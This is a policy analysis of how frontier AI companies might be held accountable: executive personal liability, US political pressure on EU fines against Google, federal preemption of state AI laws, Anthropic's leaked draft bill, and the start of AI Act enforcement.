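Bankers in nineteenth-century New England provide some of the clearest evidence on personal liability. States changed their marriage laws so that creditors could no longer take a wife's property to pay her husband's debts. The change applied only to new marriages, so bankers who married later had less to lose if their bank failed. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) found that banks run by these men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

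The banks were tiny compared with Anthropic, and their managers risked family property rather than shares in a trillion-dollar company. AI executives may have most of their wealth in their company, which gives them a reason to protect its value. But like other shareholders, they can't lose more than their shares are worth, and they gain a great deal if a risky launch succeeds.

Modern banking rules rely more on assigning responsibility to named people. Since 2016, Britain has required banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each important area. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a violation in that area. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the rules had improved individual behaviour, though answering their own regulator may have inflated that figure. Regulators have punished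 few managers under the rules, but much of the benefit may come from managers knowing in advance that the blame will fall on them.

Criminal cases after a disaster are hard to win. In 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Don Blankenship, who ran the company that owned the mine, was known for following its operations closely. A jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to violate safety standards, a minor offence, but acquitted him of the more serious charges. He served a year in prison. At an AI company, where hundreds of people may contribute to a model, prosecutors could find it even harder to show what the chief executive knew.

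The threat of prosecution can still change a technology company's behaviour quickly. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024 over crimes on the platform and its refusal to help investigators. A month later, Telegram said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Few fines on technology companies have worked as fast. But governments can abuse the power to arrest executives, so any offence that allows it should be narrow and clear.

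The AI Act and the three US state laws fine companies, not executives. Lawmakers could require the chief executive to certify that the company had carried out the tests in its safety framework, as Mark Zuckerberg had to certify Facebook's privacy compliance. The signer should be someone who can delay a launch, because if only the head of safety had to sign, the company could ignore that person's advice and blame them afterwards. The law would also have to stop companies from reimbursing executives for their fines, and it would do little good if the framework was so vague that anyone could safely certify compliance with it.

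Personal liability might be easiest to introduce through an offence of withholding evidence. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a named senior manager can face up to two years in prison if the company ignores a regulator's demand for information and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a product was dangerous.

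## Can political pressure stop regulators from using their powers?

US government pressure has probably delayed EU fines on Google and may have made some of them smaller, but there is no public evidence that it has led the EU to cancel one. US state attorneys general are in a weaker position, because Congress could take away their power to enforce AI laws.

### The fine that came four days late

The European Commission planned to fine Google over its advertising technology on Monday, 1 September 2025, but put the fine on hold hours before the announcement. Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025), in *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*, reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected to competition commissioner Teresa Ribera's plan. The EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%, and President Trump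 had threatened to retaliate if Europe went after American technology companies. Three people gave Reuters much the same account (Foo, 2025, *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties*).

The Commission denied that Šefčovič had blocked anything. It said the investigation was continuing and that commissioners decide such cases together, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*. Deciding together hardly contradicts the reports, since an objection from the trade commissioner would be part of that process.

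The US Justice Department's role is less clear. Its antitrust chief, Gail Slater, reportedly emailed Brussels to suggest a delay, but also wanted the Google cases kept separate from the trade talks. Her department was about to ask a US court to break up the same business, so she may have wanted to coordinate with the Commission rather than protect Google.

The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September, according to Macfarlanes' *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*. Senior officials had worried about the decision's severity as well as its timing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025). But a last-minute reduction seems unlikely, because Reuters' sources had predicted a "modest" fine before the delay and this was the Commission's second-largest fine against Google.

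*Blackmail or realpolitik?* (Di Sario, 2025) reports that some analysts thought the four-day delay was good strategy. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, called it an alarming precedent. Both may be right, because the delay made no difference to competition in advertising but showed Washington that a threat could get a response.

### The fines that Brussels postponed in 2026

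In spring 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had personally stopped a fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) that officials had planned to announce in March, according to heise online's *Halt of Google fine?*. The fine would have been in the single-digit billions, according to Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’*. The civil society groups that protested acknowledged in their letter, published by Check My Ads (2026), that nobody had confirmed the report.

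Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied that the case against Google was being blocked for political reasons, according to Report's *ЕК отвергает политический аспект в деле против Google, но решение затягивается* (2026). He said the Commission adopts a decision once the evidence is strong enough, and cares more about serious commitments from a company than about the fine. CGTN (2026) reported that the Commission also said that month that it had given Google extra time because the company's last proposal fell short.

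By 25 May, Handelsblatt expected the EU to fine Google in the high hundreds of millions of euros, according to Reuters' *EU plans to fine Google high triple-digit million euro sum, Handelsblatt reports* (2026). In July the newspaper reported that the EU had postponed the fine again, until after a NATO summit, out of consideration for Trump (*EU verschiebt Google-Strafe aus Rücksicht auf Trump* (2026)). The Commission announced two fines on 23 July, one over Search and one over Google Play.

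| | Advertising technology | Search and Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Reported plan | 1 September 2025, "modest" | March 2026, at least €1 billion |
| Outcome | 5 September 2025, €2.95 billion | 23 July 2026, €890 million in total |
| Commission's explanation | The investigation was still going on | The case wasn't ready, and Google needed time to improve its proposal |
| Explanation in press reports | The trade commissioner feared losing US tariff cuts | Von der Leyen wanted to avoid provoking Trump |

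The evidence for the first delay is strong, because Google knew the date and several news organizations had sources for the reason. The evidence that politics delayed or reduced the 2026 fines is weaker, since most of it comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. The final amount was 11% lower than planned if officials had intended a fine of €1 billion, and 82% lower if they had intended €5 billion. Any reduction may instead have been a reasonable reward for Google's offer to change Search, which the Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance", according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). Margarida da Silva has asked the Commission for von der Leyen's messages about the fine, which might settle the question (*Exchanges between Commission President, DG Competition and College of Commissioners*).

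Even if Handelsblatt was right, politics explains only about four months of the delay. By March, the case was already about a year past the law's benchmark, according to PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*.

### What Trump threatened, and what followed

On 24 July, the day after the fines, Trump said he would "immediately" open an investigation of the EU under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). Section 301 lets the US government impose tariffs in response to trade practices it finds unfair. Trump also promised that the penalties would be reversed. He said Google's fines totalled more than $18 billion, though the EU fines that still stand come to about $12 billion. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire" (Qazinform,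 *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*).

Four months later, the investigation apparently hadn't begun. Politico reported on 22 November that Greer's office was still preparing it and might include South Korea and Australia, according to SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. On 28 November, the Townhall column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to open it.

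The United States imposed new tariffs on the EU in July, but they covered 60 economies and concerned forced labour. Greer's findings in November were about excess factory capacity (USTR, 2026). Officials expected the EU's overall rate to stay at or below the 15% agreed in 2025 (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Prepares to Raise Tariffs on China and Other Countries*). The Commission has not reversed the fines, and Google redesigned its European search page in September.

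A threat can influence officials even if nobody carries it out. The EU exported more than €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so raising tariffs by one percentage point would cost about €5 billion a year, roughly six times the July fines. American importers would pay much of that, but European exporters would lose sales, and their governments would complain to Brussels.

Trump's main complaint is that Europe singles out American companies. Most of the largest fines do fall on them, partly because they run most of the largest platforms. But in the same month the Commission fined AliExpress, a Chinese company, €550 million, more than either of its two fines on Google.

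The US government has also put pressure on individuals. Weeks after the Commission fined X in December 2025, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed Europe's platform rules. The Justice Department later asked to support X's appeal, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. Joining a court case is a normal way to disagree with a regulator, but sanctions on a former official seem more dangerous because the people who decide the next case may wonder whether they will be able to travel to the United States. Meanwhile, X has moved to comply, and in July the Commission accepted its plan to fix the violations.

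The Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic are further evidence that the threats haven't stopped enforcement. The Commission sent them after Trump's July threat and, according to Bloomberg, now plans formal proceedings. But answering a request takes only staff time, so it is still unclear whether the Commission will fine an American AI company.

### What companies can threaten

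In June 2024, Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, in the EU that year because of the DMA. The Commission didn't relax the rules. In March 2025 it ordered Apple to open more iPhone functions to rivals' devices, and Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about two weeks later. A frontier AI company could make a similar threat about its newest model. This would be more believable than a threat to leave Europe, because the company could keep selling its older models there.

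In April 2024, Google put pressure on California lawmakers by pausing new spending on the state's news industry while they considered a bill to make it pay publishers for linking to their articles. The bill's author dropped it that August, after Google and the state agreed on a package worth nearly $250 million over five years. A lawmaker can drop a bill for any reason, but the Commission has to justify closing an enforcement case, and a complainant can challenge that decision in court.

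Companies also lobby. In early 2025, Meta indicated that it might turn to Trump if the EU treated it unfairly, but Ribera refused to delay her antitrust decision (Meyer, 2025, *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*). The Commission fined Meta two months later. European companies have had more success with the AI Act. In July 2025, the heads of 44 of them signed a letter asking for a two-year pause (CGTN, 2025, *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act*). A year later, the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, though it kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Others had also asked for a delay, so the postponement can't be attributed to the letter alone.

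Governments can also change who runs a regulator. In January 2025, British ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the head of the competition authority with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. The effects of such a change can be harder for outsiders to notice than a late fine, because they may never hear of a case that a new leader decides not to open.

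### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected, so the president can't dismiss them. Opponents of state AI laws have tried to weaken the laws instead.

| Attempt | Effect on state attorneys general |
|---|---|
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | They keep their powers, but the federal government may sue the state or withhold some broadband money |
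| A successful lawsuit against a state law | They can't enforce the parts the court blocks |
| Ten-year federal moratorium, proposed in 2025 | They couldn't have enforced most AI-specific laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | They would lose state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Trump's order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. A state could keep enforcing its law, but would have to spend money defending it in court.

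Companies can sue as well. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech. The court thought this requirement probably violated X's right to free speech. California's SB 53 also makes companies publish documents, so an AI company could try the same argument. The state would have a better defence this time, because a report on safety tests is closer to a factual product warning than to an opinion on what counts as hate speech.

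A federal law would be the most effective way to override state laws. The House of Representatives passed the ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress has still not passed a general AI law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a much narrower power to stop a model than the one the government used in June. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model,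 and no other federal agency could halt one on its own.

Outside evaluators would examine the companies and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

The need for a judge may be the least serious limit, because US courts can issue a temporary order within a day in an emergency, and a hearing would address much of the criticism of the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5. The harm threshold is a more serious limit. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the government would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was imminent.

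Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that it would override the most important state laws in exchange for transparency and little enforcement. Both prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the summer with stronger emergency powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought Anthropic's draft was weaker, but called it "pretty reasonable". He pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit shutdown powers that a president could abuse. This argument could be right even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in it after the June shutdown.

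Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It told AFP that the government would be able to "block or deter dangerous deployments" (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). It also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

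That wording matters a great deal to attorneys general because the draft would override the kinds of rules in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, along with their penalties. California's suit against OpenAI doesn't depend on SB 53, so it might survive, though OpenAI would surely argue that the federal law had replaced the older laws too. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its critics doubt that this draft meets that condition.

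### Early penalties or more talks?

In July 2026, days before the Commission's powers over AI models took effect, SaferAI and other groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen in a letter to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". The groups argued that the rules will be credible only if the Commission imposes penalties in appropriate cases. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have also called for strong enforcement, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

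The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with a company how to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where talking isn't enough.

The Commission has good reasons to begin this way. Nobody has agreed on what counts as adequate safety testing, and engineers may speak more freely if an honest answer doesn't lead straight to a fine. The Commission also has to prove intent or negligence, which is easier if it has already told the company what to fix. And if it rushed its first case and lost, other companies would fear it less.

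Talks between a regulator and a company can hide political pressure. When the European Commission gave Google more time in May, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was waiting for a better proposal or for relations with Washington to improve. A published deadline would help, because the Commission would have to explain itself if the date passed without action.

Regulators can act early without imposing an early fine. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against X within months of the main duties taking effect, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. X was fined two years after its case opened. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, it will meet Touzet's six months. At the pace of the X case, any fine would come around the end of 2028, just before Trump's term ends in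 January 2029.
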